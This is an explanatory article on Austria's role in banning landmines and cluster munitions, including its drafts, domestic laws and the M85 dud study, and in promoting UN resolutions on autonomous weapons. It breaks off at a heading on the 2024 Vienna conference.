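# Austria's humanitarian disarmament diplomacy, from landmines and cluster munitions to autonomous weapons

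## How Austria came to draft the landmine treaty

Humanitarian disarmament means banning or restricting weapons to protect people rather than to balance military power between states. Austria, a small neutral country, has practised it since the mid-1990s. Its diplomats wrote the first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 convention that bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. They later helped lead the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions (bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many small explosives). They now promote a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

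In the summer of 1997, Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* set out the reasoning roughly as follows. A treaty with a humanitarian purpose can work with looser policing than other arms treaties. One secret nuclear test would seriously damage a test ban, but a few hundred mines laid in breach of a mine ban would do much less damage, because the humanitarian crisis comes from millions of mines. Some governments that wanted to ban mines did not accept this, and the disagreement shaped the text Austria was writing.

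### The forums, the campaigners and Austria

The obvious forum for negotiating limits on landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty run from Geneva. Each of its protocols restricts one kind of weapon, and Protocol II deals with mines. The members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a stricter rule, including the states that make and lay the weapon in question. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body with 61 members in 1997, also decides by consensus. In June of that year it finally took a small step on mines by appointing a coordinator to hold talks on possible negotiations, but the Syrian delegate had to leave the room for the members to reach consensus.

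One argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries that own the weapons in the negotiations. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, made this argument in autumn 1996 before the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by vote. He said that a mine treaty without the full participation of the major producers "would be senseless".

Two organisations outside government pressed for a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) was a coalition of more than 1,000 non-governmental groups from 54 countries. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) protects war victims under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. As Maslen and Herby (1998) point out in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, the ICBL could attack a government's position in public, while the ICRC had to stay neutral but had access to ministries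 and armed forces that campaigners often lacked. Maslen and Herby were ICRC lawyers and sat in its delegation during the final negotiations.

Austria declared permanent neutrality in a 1955 constitutional law that rules out military alliances and foreign bases, and it has stayed outside NATO. This spared Austria a decision that other countries face when they ban mines, which is whether an ally may still store mines on their soil or carry them across it. According to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998), the United States had to discuss these matters with seven governments in 1998, six of them in NATO. Neutrality explains little else, since Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, were in the core group with Austria, the small set of governments that steered the treaty process.

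### From the failed review to a deadline, 1995 and 1996

In September 1995 the members of the CCW met in Vienna to revise Protocol II, and Austria called for an immediate and total ban on anti-personnel mines. Few governments had gone that far, according to Human Rights Watch's 1999 country survey *Europe/Central Asia*. The talks stalled, moved to Geneva and ended on 3 May 1996 with restrictions but no ban. The amended protocol covered civil wars as well as wars between states. It required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and to destroy themselves if an army laid them outside marked and protected fields. States could delay meeting some of these requirements for up to nine years.

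The closing statements in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996) show how far apart the delegates were. The American delegate called the result a significant advance. The ICRC's delegate called the limits on use "woefully inadequate" and expected them to encourage a new generation of mines. Austria's delegate said that national measures were useful but not enough, and welcomed a Canadian plan to bring together the states that wanted a ban, which by then numbered more than 40.

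Fifty governments met in Ottawa as full participants from 3 to 5 October 1996, with 24 more as observers. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked everyone to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby report that the appeal surprised the governments present, while the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL backed it at once. This began the Ottawa Process, a stand-alone treaty process in which willing states negotiated outside the established forums under rules they chose themselves.

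Axworthy asked Austria to write the first draft, according to Human Rights Watch. Hans Winkler, then Austria's state secretary for foreign affairs, said in his *Opening Speech* (2007) to an anniversary symposium that the Austrian delegation already had a draft with it in Ottawa. This may explain Axworthy's request, since he had just announced a deadline fourteen months away and needed a text quickly.

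The draft's main author was Thomas Hajnoczi of the Austrian foreign ministry. The drafters borrowed wording from existing treaties wherever they could, to make the text easier to accept, and they kept it short. Because no other government had a stake in a draft from a single state, Austria's embassies gave the text to their host governments in November 1996 and asked for comments. In December the UN General Assembly called for a ban treaty "as soon as possible", with more than 150 states in favour, none against and ten abstaining.

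The November draft banned the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines. States would have one year to destroy their stocks and five years to clear mines already in the ground, with a little extra time on request. They could keep some mines for training deminers. They could not make reservations, which would have let them join while exempting themselves from particular articles. Its definition of an anti-personnel mine came from the amended Protocol II and covered mines "primarily designed" to explode through a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC objected to the word "primarily" because an army could claim that a mine had some other primary purpose.

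The draft was toughest on enforcement. Any party could demand an inspection of any place controlled by a state it suspected (Walkling, 1997, *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*). A Board of Eminent Experts would reject frivolous requests and order all other inspections within 24 hours. States would also have to claim universal jurisdiction over deliberate wartime violations that killed or seriously injured people, so that they could prosecute offenders wherever the act took place. The draft contained nothing on victim assistance, which means medical care, rehabilitation and social support for the injured.

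### Austria's own mine law

Austria's standing in the process came partly from its domestic legislation. The Austrian Red Cross wrote an initial draft law with help from the ICRC and collected 120,000 signatures for a ban. Two members of parliament, Irmtraut Karlsson and Werner Amon, introduced a bill on 19 April 1996, half a year before the Ottawa conference. They proposed a separate statute instead of amendments to existing ones, partly so that other countries could copy it, according to the Austrian Parliament's interior committee report, *Bericht des Ausschusses für innere Angelegenheiten*.

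That report, of 4 December 1996, also contains the text the committee approved, which banned only anti-personnel mines that were undetectable or lacked a self-destruct mechanism. This was close to the CCW's approach and far short of the treaty that Austrian embassies had been handing out since November. Nine days later, the lower house's decision, *Beschluß des Nationalrates vom 13. Dezember 1996* (Austrian Parliament, 1996), rewrote section 2 to cover all anti-personnel mines.

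Austria's total ban on landmines took effect on 1 January 1997, a few weeks after the country had proposed one internationally. Violations, even negligent ones, carried up to two years in prison. The law was in force by the first meeting on the draft treaty, and Human Rights Watch credits it with giving Austria the credibility to host that meeting. Belgium's parliament had already passed a ban in March 1995.

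Austria gave up little under the ban. The army had already destroyed its stock of about 116,000 anti-personnel mines, mostly American M14s. *Letter dated 12 March 1997*, with which Austria's UN ambassador, Sucharipa, sent the law to New York, gives the year of destruction as 1995, while the transparency report that Austria (2026) filed under the treaty gives 1996. The mines were outdated, and the defence ministry had no plans to replace them. The ministry wanted to keep anti-tank mines and Claymore-type charges, which throw fragments in one direction when a soldier sets them off, and a revision of the bill let it keep both. An Austrian company continued to make Claymore-type charges and export them to NATO members.

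It is less clear whether Austria had ever produced the mines it banned. The Austrian Chamber of Commerce told researchers that the country had produced no anti-personnel mines, excluding Claymore types, since 1945. But reference works list an Austrian bounding mine, the SPM 75, which jumps up before it explodes. Human Rights Watch found no exact production data and could not determine whether Austria had exported the mine.

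### Vienna, Bonn and Brussels

Austria expected about 90 governments at the expert meeting it hosted in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997, which Hajnoczi chaired. By most counts 111 came, though Disarmament Diplomacy's *Landmines* (1997) gives 112. States discussed the content of a treaty in general terms, according to Maresca's *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines* (2009), and did not negotiate wording.

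Accounts differ on how much support there was. Walkling reported that about half of the 34 opening statements favoured a total ban, most of them from Latin American, African and Asian states. A month later, Harald Kreid, Austria's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told that body that 44 speakers had taken the floor and that an overwhelming majority were in favour. Kreid was promoting the process, so Walkling's count is probably the better guide to the mood. Cuba, Sri Lanka, Ecuador and South Korea defended their right to use mines in self-defence. The United States, Russia, India, Pakistan and Turkey attended only as observers, and China did not attend.

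Almost everyone thought one year was too short a time to destroy stockpiles. Accounts of the delegates' views on verification conflict. Walkling wrote that no delegate supported any verification regime, whereas Maslen and Herby describe a split between governments that wanted a system like those in disarmament treaties and governments that wanted almost none. Germany's subsequent offer to host a meeting solely on verification favours Maslen and Herby's account. The ICRC advised the delegates to seek as much verification as they could get, but not to let the question delay the ban.

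It gave similar advice about the absent powers, noting that some states had taken decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas and that most had observed it anyway. Austria had come to the same view. "We want a total ban and we want it fast," Kreid said in March, in a speech printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Statements to the CD* (1997). He accepted that the treaty might lack universal membership for a time. The alternative, the Conference on Disarmament, was unattractive. On the day the Vienna meeting ended, it had adopted an agenda for 1997 that did not specifically mention a mine ban.

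Austria issued its second draft on 14 March. It dropped the word "primarily" and instead explicitly exempted anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine. It extended the deadline for destroying stocks to three years and set a ten-year deadline for clearing minefields. States would no longer have to exercise universal jurisdiction, only to take suitable measures at home, including criminal penalties. The November draft had also condemned mines as excessively injurious and indiscriminate, and some governments had complained that this made past users into lawbreakers. The second draft replaced the condemnation with an undertaking "never under any circumstances" to use mines.

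At the Bonn meeting on verification, on 24 and 25 April, 121 countries discussed a German options paper but remained divided. The draft that Austria circulated in mid-May settled the matter for the time being. Wurst noted that it no longer contained the words "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection". Instead, a meeting of the member states could send a fact-finding mission, which was a slower and milder procedure. By this point some 70 governments had sent comments. The Austrian text also included parts of a complete treaty that the ICBL had written and circulated in January.

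At the Brussels conference of 24 to 27 June, 97 of the roughly 155 states present signed a declaration that made Austria's draft the official text for negotiations in Oslo and confirmed the aim of signing a treaty by December. Only states that supported the declaration could vote in Oslo, so a government had to accept the goal of a comprehensive ban before it could vote on the terms.

### The negotiations in Oslo

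The conference opened on 1 September 1997. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 full participants and 32 observers from the official lists. Delegations proposed at least 57 amendments. A two-thirds majority could decide if consensus failed, but the chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. He and his helpers judged which view most delegations held and moved on.

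The two-thirds rule still mattered, because delegations knew how many votes they would need to change the substance of the Austrian draft, which was the basis for negotiation. A single government could block a ban in the CCW, but in Oslo a government that wanted to weaken one needed 59 others to agree if every participant voted. African states, including some of the most heavily mined in the world, made up about a third of the participants and stayed united in support of an early ban without exceptions. Velin judged their bloc large enough to defeat any concession to the United States.

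The United States had announced only on 18 August that it would take part fully. It wanted to continue using mines in Korea. It also wanted to keep anti-tank systems that scatter anti-personnel mines around anti-tank mines, so it proposed that a mine "near" an anti-tank mine should count as an anti-handling device. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Hajnoczi chaired the working group on definitions, and the proposed change was not adopted.

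The delegates debated the Korean exception at length and refused it. The Americans then dropped it and asked for a nine-year deferral of certain provisions, which would have let them keep stockpiling mines in Korea. Australia, Germany and Spain had some sympathy for the American requests, but most delegations did not. The United States pulled out rather than force a vote it was going to lose. Axworthy said afterwards that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Delegates also resisted the American requests because Russia and China would not sign any clear ban soon, so a weaker text would at best have gained one signature.

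The final treaty provides for victim assistance, but none of Austria's three drafts did, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's history page, *Adoption of the Convention*. The Brussels declaration also left it out. The ICRC asked for it in its comments on the May draft. The ICBL proposed adding help with survivors' return to social and economic life, arguing that surgery and artificial limbs were not enough.

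Campaigners helped negotiate the article on assistance to mine victims, as at least four governments, including Austria's, had put a representative of a non-governmental organisation on their delegations. The delegates rejected a proposal to place the duty among the treaty's general obligations in Article 1 and put it in Article 6, which obliges each state "in a position to do so" to provide assistance. The Arms Control Association called this wording deliberately vague, while Velin heard negotiators call the article revolutionary. Both descriptions seem fair. No earlier arms treaty had dealt with the needs of a weapon's victims.

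The ICRC also helped shape the clearance deadline. Several governments thought ten years was unrealistic, and Britain wanted an exception for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind. The ICRC proposed keeping the ten-year deadline but letting states apply for more time, which kept pressure on them to clear mines without excluding the worst-affected countries. The main terms changed as follows between November 1996 and September 1997.

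| Subject | Draft of November 1996 | Draft of May 1997 | Final treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Mines "primarily designed" to explode through a person's presence, proximity or contact | No "primarily"; exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices | As in May, with fuller wording on anti-handling devices |
| Destruction of stocks | 1 year, plus 1 on request | 3 years | 4 years |
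| Clearance | 5 years, plus 2 on request | 10 years for minefields, "as soon as possible" elsewhere | 10 years for all mined areas, with renewable extensions of up to 10 |
| Suspected violations | Challenge inspection, on the order of an expert board | Fact-finding mission, on the decision of member states | Fact-finding mission, by majority vote of member states |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | 1 year's notice; no effect during a war | 6 months' notice; no effect during a war |
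| Reservations | None | None | None |
| Victim assistance | None | None | Duty on states "in a position to do so" |

### What Austria gained, and its later role

The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997. "The final product fulfilled our hopes," Hajnoczi said, and Human Rights Watch judged that the Oslo conference had strengthened the Austrian draft. The provisions on clearance and help for victims did become stronger, but the deadline for destroying stocks did not. A Swiss attempt to bring back compulsory prosecution, this time of a state's own nationals, failed.

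Drafting the treaty mainly let Austria set the starting point for negotiations. Its November 1996 draft already contained the complete ban and the bar on reservations, so any state that wanted an exception had to argue for it. Austria also decided, between meetings, which comments to incorporate. However, it could not keep its inspection system, and the provision that many negotiators were proudest of came from others. It also could not decide which states would join. In December 1997, 122 states signed, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

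Austria stayed closely involved, helping to design the form on which states report their stocks and minefields and giving $80,000 to Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' project for checking compliance. In September 2003 the member states chose its Geneva ambassador, Wolfgang Petritsch, to preside over the treaty's first review conference, held in Nairobi in 2004. He used the position to criticise the United States, which was not a member. When Washington announced a new landmine policy in February 2004, he asked in the title of a statement, the Nairobi Summit's *US Landmines Policy* (2004), whether the policy showed disregard for multilateralism.

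Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019) lists Austria as a member of the committee for victim assistance from 2005 to 2007 and again in 2014. Austria's own drafts of the treaty had left out victim assistance. Hajnoczi chaired the treaty in 2017 and brought its members back to Vienna that December. He spent part of the year trying to persuade more governments to join, and Austria counts Sri Lanka's accession as one result. Five European states have since withdrawn.

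## The cluster munitions ban, from Austria's own law to the 2008 treaty

Cluster munitions scatter submunitions over a wide area, which endangers civilians during an attack, and those that fail to explode remain a danger afterwards, like mines. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. The Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Außenpolitischen Ausschusses* cites UN estimates that between 700,000 and one million were duds. By the end of November these had killed 23 people and injured 177. The war persuaded many governments that the problem was urgent, but two members of the Austrian Parliament, Ulrike Lunacek and Walter Posch, had already called for an Austrian initiative to ban the weapon in December 2004, according to parliamentary records.

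### Why the issue left the CCW

Austria first worked through the CCW, where any member could block a decision. CCW members had adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2006, Austria proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and 28 other states supported it. The proposal failed for lack of consensus, and members agreed only to a few days of expert talks the following June. On the last day of the review conference, 17 November, Norway announced that it would hold a conference of its own.

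The Oslo Process, led by Norway, was a stand-alone treaty process like the Ottawa Process, which Canada had led. Forty-nine states met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 46 endorsed the Oslo Declaration. Japan, Poland and Romania declined, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed away, according to JURIST's *Austria becomes second country to ban cluster munitions*. These 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for clearance and the care of survivors. They also agreed to consider taking steps at home. France, Germany and Britain could endorse the declaration because it did not specify which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm, and the negotiators spent much of the next fifteen months arguing about that.

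Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru formed the core group. They prepared the draft texts together, whereas Austria had written the landmine drafts alone.

The Oslo Process put pressure on the CCW, whose members agreed in November 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions and scheduled seven weeks of meetings for 2008. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, doubts that they would have agreed even to this without the Oslo Process. The mandate did not promise a treaty, and Russia said it was not sure there was a practical basis for negotiation. But the mandate gave American allies in the Oslo Process another forum to turn to if the ban became too strict for them.

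### Austria's moratorium, law and stockpile

On 21 February 2007, the day before the Oslo conference opened, the Austrian government decided that its army would not use cluster munitions until an international agreement existed. It announced this moratorium in Oslo and promised that, if the treaty turned out to be weaker, it would keep the moratorium for whatever the treaty did not cover. In May, Hungary adopted a moratorium modelled on Austria's.

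The government then sent parliament a bill based on the landmine law. The bill exempted sensor-fuzed munitions, whose submunitions detect individual targets such as vehicles. In notes published by the Austrian Parliament, the government argued that these weapons neither had the wide-area effect of other cluster munitions nor left duds dangerous to people. The foreign affairs committee deleted the exemption on 27 November to widen the law's humanitarian reach. The lower house passed the amended bill on 6 December, during the Vienna conference, and the law took effect on 8 January 2008. Austria was the second country to pass such a law, after Belgium.

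The Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz über das Verbot von Streumunition* bans the development, production, purchase, sale, brokering, import, export, transit, use and possession of cluster munitions. Violations, even negligent ones, carry up to two years in prison, as under the landmine law. The law let the army and bomb disposal teams keep some munitions for training, but the committee recorded that this did not include training soldiers to use them. It gave the defence ministry three years to destroy existing stocks.

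Those stocks consisted of 12,672 artillery shells containing 798,336 submunitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. The submunitions were Israeli M85s, which have a self-destruct mechanism. Austria had bought the shells for €10.44 million from Israel's state-owned arms manufacturer in 1998 and 1999, shortly after signing the Mine Ban Treaty. It finished destroying them in November 2010, within the deadline. An Italian company did most of the work, dismantling the shells and burning the explosives.

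The government said it had adopted the moratorium, its first national step, to make Austria's leading role credible. The stockpile made that more plausible than it had been for landmines, since the army had destroyed its outdated mines before parliament banned them. The cluster shells were about ten years old and contained what many governments regarded as the most reliable submunition available, so other countries that owned cluster munitions could not easily dismiss Austria as banning weapons it had no use for. A law was also firmer than the moratorium, which ministers could have lifted without a vote in parliament.

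### The Vienna conference

Three weeks before the conference, the core group circulated a draft treaty dated 14 November, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Vienna Discussion Text* (2007). Article 2 defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to disperse explosive submunitions, followed by three blank spaces for exceptions. Disarmament Insight's *Cluster Munitions* (2007) pointed out that the definition left out the declaration's phrase "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which might have required supporters of a ban to show that each type caused such harm. Instead, a government that wanted to keep a type had to get an exception written into the treaty. Austria's first landmine draft had worked in the same way.

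On 4 December, the day before the governments met, parliamentarians held a forum in the morning and non-governmental organisations held one in the afternoon. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of about 200 groups, now wanted to ban all cluster munitions, with no transition period and no allowance for joint operations with states that still used them. Soraj Ghulam Habib, a young Afghan who had lost both legs to a submunition that also killed his cousin, spoke at the forum. A panel of serving and former officers discussed the weapon's military value. Austria's foreign minister, Ursula Plassnik, announced there that parliament would pass its ban two days later. Disarmament Insight reported that campaigners expected most governments not to follow Austria's example.

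The conference ran from 5 to 7 December and drew 138 states, about twice as many as the previous meeting in Lima in May. They included 23 of the 34 countries that had produced cluster munitions and 55 of the 79 that stockpiled them. By the coalition's count, only four countries that had used the weapon were absent: Eritrea, Israel, Russia and the United States. At the first conference in Oslo, most participants had been developed countries, many with stockpiles or allies to consider. This time about 40 African states attended, largely because Austria and Norway paid to sponsor delegates. Many of these states called for a comprehensive ban, according to Disarmament Insight, and Uganda and Zambia announced a regional meeting to work out a common African position. Paying for travel was therefore probably one of the most effective things Austria did as host.

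The news site DefenceTalk reported that France and Germany wanted exemptions in the treaty. The coalition, quoted in The Vienna Review's *Banning Cluster Bombs*, said that most of the states asking for exemptions or a transition period owned self-destructing cluster munitions, and it also named Finland, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and Britain. France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain argued that some cluster munitions were acceptable. They cited the ICRC's criticism of inaccurate and unreliable submunitions and proposed accuracy and reliability as tests for exemption. The ICRC objected that it had been describing what was wrong with almost all existing cluster munitions, not offering criteria for exemptions.

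New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, chaired these discussions. By the end, delegates had filled two of the three blank spaces with uncontroversial exceptions for munitions such as flares and smoke, leaving only one for everything the stockpiling states wanted.

The dispute over joint operations made less progress. Article 1 of the draft prohibited members from assisting anyone in a banned activity. Allies of the United States worried that their soldiers could break the treaty by serving alongside American forces that used cluster munitions, and the US government encouraged this worry. Austria, as a neutral country, had less at stake than most. The conference did not have time to discuss the issue properly.

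### The M85 study

Several governments believed that self-destructing submunitions solved the problem of duds. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) tested this belief against evidence from Lebanon, and they presented their results in Vienna. King was a British bomb disposal expert, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine clearance organisation. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the treaty process, so the study's methods deserve scrutiny.

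Israel had not released data on its strikes, so the researchers worked from debris. Each shell of the type used in Lebanon carried 49 M85s and left behind an empty casing and a separate base section. The researchers counted these remains to estimate how many submunitions had landed at a site, then counted the duds, including those other teams had already removed from known positions. They confirmed 19 places where Israel had used the M85, studied six in detail, and obtained firm figures for three.

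| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Manufacturers and several governments claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 had assumed 0.74%. At a 1% failure rate, the three sites together would have had about four duds instead of 42.

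The sample was not random, because clearance teams had reported the sites for containing duds. A strike that left none would not have been in the data, as the researchers acknowledged. Another clearance group had estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3% at a different site, though its search was limited and it expected to have missed some duds. A figure of 10% may therefore be too high as an average for the whole war. But King and colleagues also lowered their figures by excluding shells that had not opened properly. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells had left another 43 duds, which would have raised the site's rate to 25%. Conditions in Lebanon also favoured a low dud rate, since the ground was mostly hard and the ammunition was well maintained.

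The self-destruct mechanism often did not help because it depends on the same slide and detonator as the impact mechanism. After a shell ejects its M85s, a ribbon on each one unfurls and unscrews a striker. This frees a slide in the fuze, which lights a 15-second delay charge as it moves into the armed position. When the submunition lands, the striker should hit a detonator. If that fails, the delay charge should set off the same detonator a few seconds later. A torn ribbon, or a fuze bent as the submunitions scrape past each other on leaving the shell, can stop the slide and disable both systems.

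Tests did not reveal much of this, because armies usually tested on hard ground, where the impact fuze tends to work and the backup was seldom needed. States would therefore have had no reliable way to check compliance with a treaty that allowed submunitions with a failure rate below 1%. Even a low failure rate could also leave many duds. At 1%, the cluster munitions used in Lebanon would have left about 40,000.

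The researchers found that the M85 failed much less often than the older American submunitions used in the same war, although they could not tell how much of the difference was due to self-destruction. They argued that the improvement was too small to justify an exemption. Borrie reports that the presentation made a strong impression on delegates. After Lithuania withdrew from the convention, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study, and its *Notice of Re-release* (2025) argues that no newer submunition changes the study's main conclusions.

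The study examined only whether self-destruction was a sufficient safeguard. It expressly left out advanced weapons with a few larger submunitions that each seek a target, the weapons that the negotiators eventually exempted.

### Two definitions compared

The final wording of the convention's Article 2, published in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008), is broader than the Austrian law of December 2007 in some respects and narrower in others.

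| Criterion | Austrian law, 2007 | Article 2 of the convention, 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic definition | A container designed to spread explosive submunitions over an area | A conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions |
| Submunitions without a container | Not covered | Covered |
| Weight of each submunition | No limit | Under 20 kg |
| Flares, smoke and pyrotechnics | Exempt | Exempt |
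| Munitions for triggering avalanches | Exempt | Not mentioned; outside the definition, according to Austria's government |
| Munitions used only for air defence | No exemption | Exempt |
| Self-destructing submunitions | No exemption | Not exempt on that ground alone |
| Sensor-fuzed munitions | No exemption | Exempt if they meet all five conditions |

Under the five conditions, the munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kg, be able to detect and attack a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out.

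Austria's own shells were illegal under both definitions. Each contained 63 submunitions that weighed about 300 grams apiece, could not detect targets, and used a burning charge instead of an electronic self-destruct mechanism. The shells therefore failed at least four of the five conditions. France's Ogre shell, which also held 63 self-destructing submunitions, failed on number and weight. According to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), France withdrew it from service in connection with signing the convention.

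The Austrian law banned some weapons that the convention allows. One example is a shell with two 5 kg submunitions, each designed to find and strike a single vehicle and fitted with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Another is a bomb that scatters 25 kg submunitions, which the convention does not count as a cluster munition. But the convention prohibits making loose submunitions, which the Austrian law's ban on containers did not cover.

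In notes to a 2009 amendment, published by the Austrian Parliament, the government said that states and interest groups had often used Austria's law as a model and that the law had substantially influenced the convention. This may be true of the general approach, since both texts start with a broad ban and list exceptions. It is harder to believe for the most disputed exception, sensor-fuzed munitions, which the Austrian parliament had refused to exempt. The convention exempted them, though under much stricter conditions than the Austrian government had first proposed. Norway had more influence on those conditions, and suggested that a weapon should have to meet all of them.

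The 2009 amendment replaced Austria's definition with the convention's. This closed the gap for loose submunitions but also legalised the sensor-fuzed weapons that parliament had deliberately banned in 2007.

### Dublin, victim assistance and the signing

The final negotiations took place in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. Only states that had endorsed a declaration at a preparatory meeting in Wellington in February could take part fully, a rule much like the one for the landmine talks in 1997. The conference had 107 full participants and 20 observers. The rules allowed a decision by two-thirds majority if general agreement proved impossible, but the participants adopted the convention by acclamation.

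Austria's clearest contribution in Dublin was on victim assistance. The Mine Ban Treaty only obliges states "in a position to do so" to help victims. Article 5 of the new convention requires every state with victims on territory it controls to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to help victims take part in social and economic life. The core group's draft for Vienna already contained this duty, but otherwise required states only to consider guidelines and try to collect data. The final article also requires states to assess needs, draw up a plan with a budget and timetable, consult victims, and appoint an office to coordinate assistance. States may not favour cluster munition victims over people disabled by other causes. The convention also counts affected families and communities as victims.

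Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor credits Austria with a vital role in getting these provisions accepted, though it does not say what Austrian diplomats did. Fourteen other states, most of them Latin American, submitted a joint amendment to the article. The duty required little of Austria at home, as it has no cluster munition victims, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Austria* (2023). It benefited survivors elsewhere, who could now hold their own governments to specific obligations. Richer states have to help those governments only if they are "in a position to do so".

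In return for accepting a strong ban, allies of the United States got Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapon, or expressly request its use when they alone control the choice of munitions. The Cluster Munition Coalition criticised the article sharply. Austria reads it narrowly. It holds that members must still discourage their allies from using cluster munitions and may not let allies store or transport the weapon on members' territory. The deadlines also became looser, as they had for landmines. States got eight years to destroy stocks instead of the six in the Vienna draft, and ten years to clear land instead of five.

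Ninety-four states signed the convention in Oslo on 3 and 4 December 2008, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not sign. Austria ratified the convention on 2 April 2009 and was one of the first 30 states, whose ratifications brought it into force on 1 August 2010.

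## How Austria applied the method to autonomous weapons

After the cluster munitions ban, Austria took the humanitarian approach to nuclear weapons. In December 2014 it hosted a conference in Vienna on the weapons' humanitarian impact, which 158 states attended. At the end it issued a pledge, in its own name, to work towards filling the "legal gap" in the prohibition of nuclear weapons, and 127 states eventually endorsed it. The UN General Assembly then convened negotiations in which states could decide by vote, and in July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. No nuclear-armed state took part. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian career diplomat, was one of the treaty's architects. He headed the foreign ministry's disarmament department in 2014 and again in 2024, when Austria held a conference on autonomous weapons. He is now Austria's ambassador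 to the UN in Geneva, where the CCW meets.

### A second forum in New York

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Austria called for a ban in April 2018. That August it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument to keep "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The proposal did not get the consensus it needed, so the CCW's expert group kept discussing the subject without a mandate to negotiate. Many of its participants came to favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest. Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that Russia, the United States and several others blocked it.

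Austria stayed in the CCW but also took the issue to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision. In 2022, 70 states supported a joint statement there. In 2023 Austria introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons with Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to four with 11 abstentions. Further resolutions followed each year. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

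| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | States should hold informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | The CCW expert group should complete a set of elements for an instrument | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | The CCW should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

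Support for the resolutions was high from the start and hardly changed, while their requests became more demanding. The early votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty, since a government could agree to a survey or a round of consultations without wanting a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the next two.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, an April 2026 speech to Asian and Pacific officials, Kmentt (2026) explained why Austria works in two forums at once, saying that "one single forum is not enough". Many states, particularly in Southeast Asia, do not belong to the CCW, and others cannot afford to follow its meetings. Yet these states will also face the consequences of autonomous weapons, which will be cheap and spread easily. He also pointed out that the CCW's expert group concentrates on international humanitarian law, the law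 that governs conduct in war, and largely leaves out human rights, criminal law, proliferation and the risk of accidental escalation.

The consultations took place in New York in May 2025. Kmentt valued them partly because they gave the chair of the CCW's expert group a wider range of opinion to draw on. He also said the resolutions had set clear expectations for that group. Austria was therefore using the Assembly to push the CCW towards a result rather than replace it, at least up to the end of 2026.

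### The Vienna conference of April 2024

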